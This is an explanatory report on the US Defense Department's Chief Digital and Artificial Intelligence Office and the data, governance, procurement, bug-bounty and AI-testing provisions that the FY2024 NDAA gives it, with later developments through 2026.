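# The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024

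## What is the CDAO, and whom does it answer to?

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the US Department of Defense's shared data and artificial intelligence (AI) systems and writes policy on how the rest of the department uses them. Its head is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer ("the Officer"). Since August 2025 the Officer has answered to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, who is also the department's chief technology officer. Before that the Officer answered to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who handles the department's day-to-day management. In November 2026 the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, but the older name remains in the statutes.

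Many of the Officer's powers and duties come from the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for Fiscal Year 2024, Public Law 118-31 ("the 2024 Act"). An NDAA is the yearly law in which Congress sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Separate appropriations acts provide the money, so Congress can order a program in an NDAA without funding it. In the 2024 Act, Congress gave the Officer power over the data of every component of the department, including the military services, combatant commands and agencies, and put the Officer in charge of a Governing Council of senior officials. It also extended the CDAO's purchasing authority and added testing and reporting duties.

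Few of these provisions make sense alone, because Congress often makes defense law by amending earlier defense law. The official record of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) lists references to 45 older public laws. Readers need to know a little about three of them to follow the CDAO's part of the Act, and these three are easiest to understand alongside the office's history.

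### From the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to the CDAO

The CDAO's main ancestor is the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Defense Department set up by memo on June 27, 2018. The JAIC was placed under the Chief Information Officer, according to *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a brief from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Its job was to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year and to run a few large ones, in fields such as predictive maintenance and disaster relief. Section 238 of the NDAA for Fiscal Year 2019, which Congress passed that summer, requires the Secretary of Defense to draw up a strategic plan for AI and coordinate the department's AI work, according to *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018), a commentary from the think tank CNAS.

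Congress has kept amending section 238 ever since. Section 232 of the *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021) inserted the word "acquire" before "develop", so that the department's AI activities covered buying as well as building. It also added a subsection under which the JAIC's director would report directly to the Deputy Secretary for two years, or longer if the Deputy Secretary chose to keep the arrangement and notified the congressional defense committees (the armed services committees and defense appropriators of both houses). Because section 232 consists mostly of edits, the resulting duties are found in section 238 as amended. Congress also defined the JAIC to include "any successor", which let the center's duties pass to whatever replaced it.

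In section 808 of the FY2021 NDAA, Congress gave the JAIC's director acquisition authority, the power to enter into and manage contracts in one's own right. The authority covered up to $75 million a year in new contracts and was set to expire on October 1, 2025. Section 1541 of the 2024 Act amends that provision.

Congress moved the JAIC from the Chief Information Officer to the Deputy Secretary on January 1, 2021, eleven months before the CDAO's founding. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, recorded the change in its summary of the law. Congress had set up this reporting line for a trial period, and the CDAO's founders kept it. Accounts of the office's origin tend to skip the 2021 change, and the Congressional Research Service describes the CDAO's creation as the step that moved AI up to the Deputy Secretary.

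Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, ordered the creation of the CDAO on December 8, 2021, and it opened on February 1, 2022. Her second memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), set out the merger. The CDAO absorbed the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists with commercial experience), and Advana, a data-analytics platform developed under the department's Comptroller. It also took in the Chief Data Officer's staff, but the NDAA for Fiscal Year 2020 required the Chief Data Officer to report through the Chief Information Officer, and a memo cannot override a law. Hicks therefore "operationally aligned" the Chief Data Officer to the CDAO, left the formal reporting line in place, and told the CDAO to draft legislation to change it.

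The merger produced an unusual office. The Officer became a Principal Staff Assistant, one of the senior officials who advise the Secretary on a particular field. Most of those officials stick to policy, but Craig Martell, then the Officer, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that the CDAO had to "do and deliver" as well (Martell 2024, *Statement for the Record*). He could point to more than 100,000 users on Advana.

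In December 2022, Congress used section 212 of the FY2023 NDAA to update the titles of officials named in earlier AI law. It replaced the JAIC's director with a senior official designated by the Secretary, as the budget publication Federal Budget IQ explained. In section 1513, Congress told the Deputy Secretary to set up projects in data management, AI and digital solutions and to assign responsibility for running and funding them. A year later, Congress used section 1513's definition of "component" in its *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle C*, which opens with the Officer's power over data.

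### How the 2024 Act passed, and why its section numbers cause trouble

The House passed its version of the bill, H.R. 2670, on July 14, 2023, by 219 votes to 210. The Senate passed a different text on July 27 by 86 to 11. A conference committee of members from both chambers negotiated a single bill and filed its report on December 6. The Senate agreed to it on December 13 (87 to 13) and the House on December 14 (310 to 118), and President Biden signed it on December 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024). The chambers had not convened a formal conference for the two previous years.

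At least three texts of the "FY2024 NDAA" were in circulation within six months, and only the last is law. Provisions drop out or change wording between versions, and section numbers shift. The clause that became section 238 of the 2019 law was section 226 in the Senate version. The Senate Armed Services Committee also listed a clause on the Officer's role as section 238 of its own bill for Fiscal Year 2023, but the enacted counterpart is section 212. A search for "section 238" and the CDAO can turn up two different provisions, one of which never became law under that number.

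Ideas also come from separate bills. Section 4 of S. 3050 proposed a bug bounty program for AI "products", which would pay outsiders for finding flaws in them. The 2024 Act has its own bug bounty section, which covers AI "models" instead.

Press and wiki summaries sometimes present bill text as the 2024 Act, and some describe the previous year's law instead. The two laws are easy to confuse because both contain sections on data and AI, and "the 2023 NDAA" could mean either one, since the NDAA for Fiscal Year 2023 became law in December 2022 and the one for Fiscal Year 2024 in December 2023. Summaries that cite both the section and the public law number, 118-31, are the safest to trust.

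### The 2025 move under research and engineering

The CDAO went without a permanent charter for almost three years. Hicks had wanted one ready for approval by June 1, 2022. The DoD Office of Inspector General found it still in draft in June 2024, and concluded that the rest of the department had no clear definition of the CDAO's responsibilities. Hicks signed the charter that November as the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5105.89, Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024). Under it, the Officer also serves as Chief Data Officer and "reports directly to the Secretary of Defense", with no mention of the Deputy Secretary in between.

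That arrangement lasted nine months. On August 14, 2025, Hicks's successor, Stephen Feinberg, put the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, with immediate effect. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*, Feinberg's memo gave Michael 60 days to produce an AI strategy for the whole department and 120 days to recommend a future for the CDAO's two big platforms, Advana and the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and supports command and control. The charter was also to be revised. Congress had fixed the JAIC's reporting line for two years, but that period was long over by then. The Congressional Research Service's brief on the move listed fixing the CDAO's reporting line in law as something Congress might consider, which suggests that no such requirement was in force.

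Feinberg argued that AI research, engineering and fielding belong in one organization. He said a single technology chief could set strategy and carry it out, and the big platforms would have a clear owner and budget. He also promised to reduce management overhead and keep the office's statutory duties intact. The CDAO (2025) announced that the move would speed up AI adoption. There was some reason to want a change. DefenseScoop described an exodus of senior leaders and technical staff in the months before the memo, and a finding by Congress's auditors that the CDAO had not properly defined or identified the department's AI workforce. Direct access to the department's leadership had not prevented these problems or produced a timely charter.

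The critics mostly objected to treating military AI as research. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, held that the department's problem was promising pilots that never spread, and that housing AI with research would lead the services to see it as still experimental. They also expected practical harm because the CDAO's projects and policies would now have to pass through the ordinary administrative and budget process. Their best example is CJADC2, a program to connect command and control across the services and regional commands. With the CDAO leading it, the program reached a minimum usable version in eighteen months and global deployment six months later. The example is good, but it is only one, and both writers had held senior Pentagon posts under the old arrangement, Plumb as Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer.

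Other former officials made a similar case in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025). Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, thought the forces would conclude that AI was no longer a priority, whatever Feinberg intended. He also pointed out that the memo made no provision for the CDAO's ties to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations, even though they had been testing its tools in the field. Michael Horowitz said the move would work if the services were already adopting AI on their own and no longer needed a powerful central office to push them. Another former official, whom Breaking Defense did not name, thought that folding AI into the department's regular organization would be healthy if AI had become routine, but that the research directorate seemed the wrong place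 from which to deploy anything quickly.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the department, once reported to the same Under Secretary, and the Congressional Research Service cites senior officials as saying that this had "impeded its influence". Congress responded in section 913 of the 2024 Act by requiring the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. The two offices differ a good deal, so the example is weak evidence about the CDAO, but it shows that Congress can change a reporting line when it considers the matter important enough.

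### The office in 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Cameron Stanley as the Officer on January 12, 2026, MeriTalk reported. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services and had previously run Project Maven, the department's early effort to apply AI to intelligence data. Hegseth also expanded Michael's responsibilities. The CDAO is now in one group with the research agency DARPA and several other organizations, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* (the Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025). The group also includes the Defense Innovation Unit, which is "operationally aligned" under Michael. Hicks used the same phrase in 2021 for an official whose reporting line Congress had fixed, and it probably serves the same purpose here.

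By May 2026 officials were calling the 2025 move a success. Andrew Mapes, then the acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had made AI more prominent in the department and the CDAO faster, partly because the CDAO no longer had to run its own business office. The CDAO's output that year gives this some support. On its *Organization* page, the office reported a million users and nearly 40 million prompts for GenAI.mil, its platform of commercial generative AI tools. It also reported a drone project with US Special Operations Command that went from development to fielded use in 90 days, and another project with Indo-Pacific Command, so the ties Shanahan was worried about evidently survived. Forty prompts per user is modest, but it is hard to reconcile with the fear that AI would remain a laboratory project. It is unclear how much of this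 the new reporting line explains, because the office also got a new head in January, and a new AI strategy with seven priority projects.

On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanley still leads it, with Mapes as principal deputy. The department announced no new reporting line and said that existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue. Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new vocabulary does not alter existing rules on AI unless Congress legislates. The Officer's duties under the 2024 Act therefore stand.

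However, the office has become less transparent. In September 2026, the CDAO's *Leadership* page listed nine people, including the directors of its main platforms and the deputy for policy. Vincent found that by late November the redesigned site listed only Stanley and Mapes, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System.

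## What power over data did the law give, and what does the Governing Council do?

Under section 1521(a) of the 2024 Act, the Officer "may access and control, on behalf of the Secretary of Defense, any data" that a component collects, acquires, accesses or uses, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 1521*, an online copy of the text. The Officer must use this power in a way "consistent with" section 1513 of the previous year's NDAA.

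In the NDAA for Fiscal Year 2020, Congress had already given the Defense Department's Chief Data Officer access to all of the department's data, from warfighting missions to the back office, as Federal News Network's *Pentagon racing to establish new chief data officer within CIO's office* reported. By the time of the 2024 Act, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer and the Chief Data Officer were "functionally identical", according to *Building a DoD Data Economy* (2024), a study by the Defense Innovation Board, the department's panel of outside advisers. Congress had by then removed the requirement that the Chief Data Officer report through the Chief Information Officer.

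The main addition in 2024 was the word "control", which Congress did not define. It could mean deciding who else may see a dataset, copying the data to a shared platform, or telling the data's owner what format to keep it in. A military service might accept one of these and oppose the others.

The word "may" in section 1521(a) gives the Officer a power but no duty to use it, so a combatant command that wants another component's data cannot rely on the section to make the Officer get it. Senators Manchin and Rounds made this explicit in S. 3004, the U.S. Senate's *To specify control and management of Department of Defense data* (2023), under which the Officer would "maintain the authority, but not the requirement" to access and control data. The enacted wording is shorter and probably has the same effect. The senators may have written "maintain" because they thought the Officer already had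 the authority.

### What components already had to do

Section 1513 works through the Deputy Secretary. In it, the U.S. Congress told the Deputy Secretary to hold the heads of components accountable for making their data available under a memo that Hicks had issued in May 2021, the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021). The memo contains five "data decrees":

1. Share data as widely as possible and secure the rights to use it, because all of it is a resource for the whole department.
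2. List data assets in a catalog that spans the department, with common specifications for connecting to them.
3. Provide automated interfaces that outside systems can read, using industry standards and avoiding proprietary technology.
4. Store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software.
5. Follow industry's best practice on authentication, access management, encryption and monitoring.

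Only the first decree depends mostly on a component's willingness to share data. A component that agrees to share everything can still fail to meet the next three because its systems are old.

Section 1513 also gives components some protection. They share data under plans "approved by the head of the component and the Deputy Secretary", so the head of each component has a say in the terms. A service's lawyers could argue that the Officer's power, to be "consistent with" this section, must be exercised under an approved plan, which would give the head of the service something close to a veto. The Officer's lawyers could reply that the plans cover what components share voluntarily, and that section 1521(a) lets the Officer obtain the rest. The Officer has the better argument, since section 1521(a) would otherwise add very little, but Congress did not settle the point.

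The definition of "component" is also narrow, covering only the military departments, the combatant commands and the Defense Agencies. It excludes the Joint Staff, the Secretary's own office and the department's field activities, though the directors of the field activities did receive the 2021 memo. The Officer would have to rely on the older right of access for data from these excluded bodies.

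Section 1544(a)(13), in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023), required the Secretary to issue "guidance and directives" by April 2024 on how the Officer would use the authority to "access, control, and maintain" component data. The word "maintain" does not appear in section 1521(a), and its use here suggests that someone in Congress pictured the Officer looking after data as well as reading it.

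It is unclear whether the Secretary ever issued this guidance. The CDAO released a memo on the same subject around the start of 2024. *Enhancing enterprise data access and availability* (Garrett, 2024) described it for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's network infrastructure. In the memo, the CDAO encouraged components to work out what they would need to give shared data platforms audited, read-only access. The memo was probably not the guidance Congress wanted, because it pointed components to existing policy and came from the CDAO instead of the Secretary. Even if the Secretary did issue guidance by the deadline, the Inspector General still found confusion over the CDAO's responsibilities two months later.

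### A worked example: the Navy's repair records

Suppose the CDAO wants to predict shortages of helicopter parts and asks the Navy for its repair records. The Navy declines because it worries that the records show which aircraft cannot fly and that analysts outside the service will misread them.

Section 1521(a) covers the records because the Department of the Navy is a component and collects them. The Navy cannot object that the Officer has no standing to ask for them, because the Officer acts on behalf of the Secretary of Defense, to whom the Navy answers. The Navy also cannot claim the records as its private property under the first data decree.

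Congress set no deadline for handing over data and no penalty for refusing, and it named nobody to decide the dispute. The 2021 Department of Defense memo told the Chief Data Officer to "facilitate the adjudication" of such disputes, which implies that someone else decides them. In practice, the Officer would probably take the matter to the Deputy Secretary, who can hold the Navy's leaders to account under section 1513. Since the 2025 realignment, the Officer would have to go through the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering first. The 2024 Act strengthens the Officer's case, but the final decision would rest with the Deputy Secretary, who could already order the Navy to comply before the Act passed.

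Getting the data is harder if the helicopter's manufacturer holds some of the records. Section 1521(a) extends to data that the Navy only "accessed, or used", which seems to include data on a vendor's platform. But the Officer probably gets no better rights than the Navy bought. The Defense Innovation Board found that the department often lacks the contractual rights to combine data from different vendors' systems, and that contractors can lose revenue by opening theirs up. It wanted Congress to use the NDAA for Fiscal Year 2025 to require clear language on data rights and interoperability in every vendor agreement.

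### Obstacles that a legal power does not remove

Even if the Navy cooperated, it might struggle to provide its data. In a study published in January 2024, weeks after the Act became law, the Defense Innovation Board concluded that access was the central obstacle to using data, and that components had found the data decrees hard to carry out because implementation lacked focus. Over 90 days, the Board's members had consulted almost 100 data leaders across the department, along with people from industry and universities. More than two years passed between the decrees and the first routine, data-driven evaluations of the Secretary's senior staff.

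The board learned that the US Postal Service was sometimes the fastest and most reliable way to transfer a large dataset. A naval architect reported that most towing-tank data from before the 1990s existed only as paper reports and printed graphs in inaccessible repositories. Someone in an Air Force innovation cell described airmen who arrived with ideas for apps, some already coded, and gave up when the cybersecurity staff asked what would happen if Russia got into the database. Access was also more limited at higher classification levels. The CDAO counted about 475 business systems on the unclassified network and 50 on the Secret one.

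Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and people who agree to talk about data access are likely to have complaints about it, so the study cannot show how common these problems are. But it makes a good case that legal authority was only part of the problem, since giving the Officer complete control over paper records would not digitize them.

The Defense Innovation Board thought that the Officer's powers as Chief Data Officer remained unclear beyond the right of access, and that many people mistook the CDAO for an AI office with no responsibility for data. It asked the Deputy Secretary to issue a clarifying memo and to hold regular high-level meetings to evaluate data leaders in the services and combatant commands. After that, the Officer might oversee a central fund for data work. Such a fund might well achieve more than section 1521(a), since a component that refuses to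 share data usually has a budget to protect and an old system to replace. The board did not want one access standard for the whole department because components' needs differ too much, so its study offers little support for reading "control" as the power to impose uniform rules.

### Data on foreign "key terrain"

Section 1523 covers much less data but is far more demanding. It requires the Secretary, acting through the Officer, to provide the infrastructure and purchasing arrangements needed to understand "foreign key terrain and relational frameworks in cyberspace". Congress defined neither term. Soldiers call a place key terrain if holding it gives either side a marked advantage, so in cyberspace the term presumably means things like the networks and servers that a foreign military depends on. "Relational frameworks" probably means the links between them and the people or organizations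 who use them. The purposes Congress listed are planning cyber operations, warning of foreign military activity, and judging how to act and react in strategic competition.

The Officer starts with an inventory, which the law calls a "baseline", of the data that the department's intelligence agencies, services, commands and other components already hold on the subject. The Officer then decides which holdings are essential, plans how to improve them, and appoints one or more "executive agents" to enhance the data and acquire tools for analyzing it. The Officer must also ensure that AI and other advanced analytics are applied to the data, and that components' holdings are accessible for the listed purposes. So if the Navy withheld data on a foreign military's servers, the Officer would have a duty to pursue it, but would have no such duty for the repair records.

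Such data can easily include information about Americans, for example when they communicate with someone on a foreign network. The Officer must therefore coordinate with the Assistant to the Secretary for Privacy, Civil Liberties, and Transparency to make sure that any collection, purchase, use or retention of data follows the law, including the standards on US persons and anyone else in the United States. The privacy official has no explicit veto, however. Subsection (e) sets a firmer limit by providing that nothing in section 1523 authorizes the department to acquire data, including commercially available data, in a way that other law does not already allow, or to use it for a new purpose. The department can still buy from data brokers where it could lawfully do so before.

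CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, summarized the Senate's version as an order to provide data and analytics on the "cyber-social terrain" for offensive and defensive information operations. That phrase suggests mapping who talks to whom online and what might influence them. The enacted text drops both the phrase and the reference to information operations, and emphasizes foreign networks and cyber operations instead. Some of the Senate's idea may survive in the term "relational frameworks", and "strategic competition" is broad enough to cover influence campaigns.

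The Officer must brief the House and Senate defense and intelligence committees on all this twice a year. The briefings don't have to be public, and given the subject they probably never will be.

### The Governing Council

In section 1521(b), Congress rewrote part of section 238 of the 2019 law to create the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Governing Council. The Officer heads it. The other members are:

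- the Under Secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and policy;
- the Chief Information Officer, the Director of Administration and Management, and the director who evaluates costs and programs;
- the J-6, the Joint Staff's directorate for communications and computer systems;
- the acquisition executives of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments.

The law gives the research official's title as Under Secretary for "Research and Evaluation", a post that does not exist. This looks like a slip, since the Senate bill S. 3004 had the correct title, "Research and Engineering". The council's membership favors the people who buy and oversee technology over those who hold and use data. No combatant command has a seat of its own, and neither do the services' chief data officers.

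The Council is supposed to simplify the department's organization for AI, coordinate with the defense industry, review AI spending and give regular updates on how the department is adopting AI. It issues guidance on ethics, on reducing bias, and on who may get access to data, models, tools and test infrastructure. It also recommends how forces should use AI in operations, keeps a scorecard of how well the department follows the data decrees, and runs an education program for personnel. The Council can give itself further duties.

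It is doubtful that any of this binds the members. Congress described the Council's job as "policy oversight" and gave it no voting rules or means of enforcement. The chair decides how much AI spending to review, but Congress did not specify what happens to a program that fails the review. In the Navy example, the Council could issue guidance that repair records should be shared and give the Navy a poor mark on the scorecard. The Navy's acquisition executive, who sits on the Council, could accept both and still not send the records. The Secretary could then turn the guidance into an order. The scorecard might also embarrass senior officials into complying if the Deputy Secretary reads it.

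The realignment made the chair's position more awkward because the Officer now leads a body that includes the Officer's own boss, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Section 1521(b) does not forbid this, but an Officer reviewing the research directorate's AI spending would be checking a superior's budget, and the other Under Secretaries may suspect that the chair's proposals come from the research directorate. But an Officer who struggled to influence the military services alone may do better with an Under Secretary's support, as long as the two agree.

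The Council must meet at least twice each fiscal year. Its first report to the Secretary and the congressional defense committees was due in June 2024, with further reports at least every 18 months, so the second should have followed by December 2025. It is unclear whether the Council has kept to this schedule. The law does not require it to announce its meetings or publish its reports, so a lack of public records would be weak evidence that it has not.

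### New duties, and a rival committee

Congress expanded the Council's duties a year later. ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225* requires the Council to identify AI models and advanced AI technologies that would endanger national security if an adversary got access to them. The Council must also develop strategies to keep adversary countries from using powerful models without authorization, and recommend action to Congress and other federal agencies. These duties go well beyond the Council's original job of coordinating the department's own use of AI. Section 225 added no members or powers, though many of the models belong to private companies, over which the Council has no authority.

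The NDAA for Fiscal Year 2026 (Public Law 119-60) also has an AI subtitle, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes. Section 1535 of that law requires a separate body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, to prepare the department for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human experts in most fields. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the Officer is only a member.

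According to *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the committee must meet at least every three months, report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and shut down at the end of that year. Its report must cover policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, a forecast of where the technology is going, its likely effects on military operations, and what adversaries are doing. The last topic overlaps with the Council's new duty. Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget for the committee, and the commentary warns that busy principals may delegate the work to subordinates who write a report that satisfies Congress but leave the hard disagreements for later. The Governing Council is open to the same criticism, and the Deputy Secretary doesn't chair it.

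The department had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of whether it had, though nothing required an announcement. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March asking for a staff briefing. The same law creates a team under the Officer to assess the department's AI models. The team includes the combatant commands' chief AI officers, who are not on the Council. Three bodies now write rules for military AI, which has made it harder for the Council to fulfill its duty to "streamline" the department's AI organization.

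Proposals for the NDAA for Fiscal Year 2027 would expand the Officer's job again. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list from a group that supports military veterans in Congress, includes a measure to make the Officer responsible for addressing threats from AGI. In June 2026, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina offered a long version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would require the Officer to run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative", hold wargames, track China's progress, and study whether the department should build AGI itself in a secure project. The amendment would not change the paragraph on the Council.

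The reporting requirements in Harrigan's text may matter more for the existing law than the rest of it does. The Officer would have to send the congressional defense committees measurable benchmarks for every duty in section 238(d), the subsection that contains the Council's duties. The Secretary would report each year on progress and explain any missed benchmarks. The Secretary would also have to assess how well the CDAO has performed its duties since 2018, including "specific deficiencies". An amendment offered to the Rules Committee may never reach a vote. If Congress enacted this one, the armed services committees would have benchmarks for judging the Council, which the 2024 Act did not give them.

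## What may the CDAO buy, and what must it test and report?

The CDAO may award up to $75 million in new contracts each year on its own authority until the end of September 2029. This authority comes from section 808 of the NDAA for Fiscal Year 2021, which Congress wrote for the JAIC and extended in section 1541 of the 2024 Act. The 2024 Act also gave the Officer duties with fixed deadlines, nearly all of them in 2024. Most of these duties concern testing AI.

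### Buying in its own name

Only certain officials can commit the government to a contract. An office without such officials, even one with its own budget, has to ask another agency's contracting staff to buy for it and wait its turn. Section 808 requires the Secretary to delegate the functions of a "head of an agency" to the Officer for the CDAO's own purchases. An acquisition executive on the Officer's staff supervises the buying, negotiates agreements with other parts of the department, and represents the CDAO when the services plan related programs.

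The acquisition executive remains subordinate to the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment on acquisition matters. Because the Officer now answers to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, two Under Secretaries have a say in what the CDAO buys.

The CDAO was slow to use the authority. According to the CDAO's *Welcome*, a set of slides from its procurement forum, the CDAO inherited the authority through Hicks's two founding memos, but its procurement office only became operational on November 30, 2023. That was almost three years after Congress passed section 808 and three weeks before President Biden signed the 2024 Act. The authority was then due to expire on October 1, 2025, which left the procurement office 22 months to use it.

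Section 1541 moves the expiry date to October 1, 2029. Contracts that the CDAO signs before then can run to their end. The section also tightens the staffing rule. The original text, which Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* reproduces, required the Secretary to "provide" at least ten full-time employees with experience in fields such as program management and cost analysis. The Secretary could have met that requirement once and then let the number fall. Now the CDAO must have at least ten "at any given time". They must still come from the department's existing personnel, so the section creates no new posts. The minimum still applies although the CDAO no longer runs its own business office. It is unclear whether that change affected the contracting staff.

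The Secretary had 30 days to send the congressional defense committees a plan for using the authority, and 90 days to demonstrate a working capability that the CDAO had bought with it. The demonstration had to cover how the CDAO and its users agreed on requirements, how testers checked the product and how it reached users. The Officer also had to compare the benefits and difficulties of buying independently and buying through other federal agencies, which could help Congress judge whether the CDAO needed its own procurement office.

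Section 1541 is weaker than the original section 808 in one respect. Section 808 barred the Secretary from using the authority until 30 days after giving Congress a plan. Section 1541 only sets a deadline for the plan, so the CDAO can keep signing contracts even if Congress never receives it. The drafting is also a little careless. The text refers to paragraph (4) for the contents of the demonstration, which are in paragraph (3), and it still requires the plan to assess staffing needs only up to September 2025.

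### The ceiling is still $75 million

The enacted amendment replaced the list of fiscal years but did not change the CDAO's yearly limit. govinfo's *Research and Engineering Generally*, the official US Code chapter whose notes include the amended section 808, gives the limit as $75 million in each of fiscal years 2024 through 2029. Some summaries give a higher figure, such as AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2024 AI Provisions*, which lists an increase from $75 million to $125 million under "section 827" of the Act. The larger figure appears to come from the House bill, which would have raised the limit.

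Over those six years the CDAO can therefore commit at most $450 million to new contracts under section 808. If it signed one for $60 million in November, another for $20 million in March would exceed the annual ceiling. The CDAO would then have to wait for the new fiscal year in October, make the second contract smaller, or ask another agency to sign it. It can always ask another agency, because the ceiling covers only new contracts under this authority, not the CDAO's total spending. The ceiling mostly determines how much the office can buy without another agency's help, and inflation has reduced that amount every year since 2021.

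### A bug bounty that the Officer need not run

The bug bounty in section 1542 covers "foundational" AI models, which the Act defines as adaptive generative models trained on broad sets of unlabeled data and usable for different tasks with minimal fine-tuning. This definition includes the large language models behind chatbots, but probably not a program trained on labeled photographs only to recognize vehicles, even though an error in that program could be more dangerous.

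The Officer had to develop a bounty program by June 19, 2024, for foundational models that the department was integrating into its missions and operations, if Congress provided the money. The Officer "may" carry out the program but does not have to, so developing it without running it would comply. Congress also specified that nothing in the provision requires the department to run the bounty before it integrates a model. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* reports that both chambers had included a bounty in their bills, so the optional wording was probably not a concession to a reluctant chamber.

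The clause on contracts may have more practical effect. The Secretary must ensure, "as may be appropriate", that the department's contracts allow for participation in the bounty. Without such a term, a vendor could object that its license forbids outsiders from probing its model, and the department would have to negotiate for permission after it had paid. But "as may be appropriate" lets contracting officers omit the term, and a vendor is in a good position to ask for that if the department badly wants its product.

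The CDAO has held similar exercises. In January 2024 it announced two "bias bounties", organized with the companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd and the group BiasBounty.AI. In the first, from January 29 to February 27, members of the public competed for money by trying to make an open-source chatbot give biased answers in situations relevant to the department. It opened 38 days after the 2024 Act became law, so the CDAO had almost certainly started planning it before then.

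A second kind of exercise used red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The CDAO and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence had more than 200 clinicians and health analysts from the military medical system compare three large language models on two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. The testers reported more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, which the CDAO announced in January 2025. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts they tried or how serious the findings were. Still, a doctor is more likely than someone without medical training to notice that a summary has left out a drug allergy, and the CDAO ran the tests before anyone relied on the models for patients.

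Neither exercise quite matches section 1542. The bias bounty offered prizes to outsiders, but they looked for one type of flaw in a chatbot that the department was not obviously putting into service. The medical exercise tested plausible military uses, but the testers were the department's own people. The Officer could reasonably include both in the briefing that Congress required by December 22, 2024, which covers whatever bounty programs the Officer "considers relevant". But neither is evidence that the CDAO has a standing program through which someone who finds a flaw in a deployed model can report it and get paid.

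### Test it, fix it or stop using it

Section 1544(b) goes further because it covers any AI technology the department uses, generative or not, and can lead the department to switch a system off. The House bill had a separate section 220 on a process for responsible AI, according to the table of contents published by the U.S. Congress. The enacted law puts the process after a list of fourteen plans and guidance documents, including one on generative AI, where it is easy to overlook.

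Suppose the Navy has handed over its helicopter repair records after all, and the CDAO has built a tool that predicts parts shortages. The Navy uses it at shore bases and on ships.

The Officer begins by validating and selecting a framework for "test, evaluation, verification, and validation" that puts responsible AI principles into practice. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need. Under the five principles the department adopted in 2020, its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles are too general to test against, so the Secretary must also develop clear criteria. For a tool that predicts shortages of Navy parts, one criterion might be that it warns of at least 80 percent of shortages a month in advance, at sea as well as ashore. The criteria must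 also account for weaknesses that Chinese, Russian or other hostile AI could exploit. For example, an intruder might insert false repair records to make the Navy stock the wrong parts.

Testers then assess the tool against the criteria. It fails because it would have predicted 90 of the last 100 shortages at shore bases but only 50 of the last 100 on ships, where crews keep patchier records. If the framework had required only an average across the fleet, and most shortages had occurred ashore, the tool might have passed and continued to miss shortages on ships. Congress left such choices to the Officer, and they largely determine how strict the process is.

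After that, the department must "report and remediate" the problem. Congress did not specify who receives the report, who pays for the repairs or how long they may take. The CDAO collects better records from the ships and retrains the tool, which raises the score at sea to 60.

If remediation has been unsuccessful, the department must discontinue the tool "until effective remediation is achievable". Read literally, this would let the Navy start using the tool again as soon as a fix became possible, before anyone had made it, though Congress surely meant that the fix should work first. Deciding when remediation has failed is a more serious difficulty. The Officer would presumably decide, as the official through whom the Secretary runs the process, but a commander who likes the tool could keep asking for another round of repairs, because the text sets no time limit. The text also doesn't address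 whether the Navy could keep using the tool ashore, where it works well. It contains no exception for urgent operations, so a commander who needed the tool in wartime would have to argue that the repairs were still under way.

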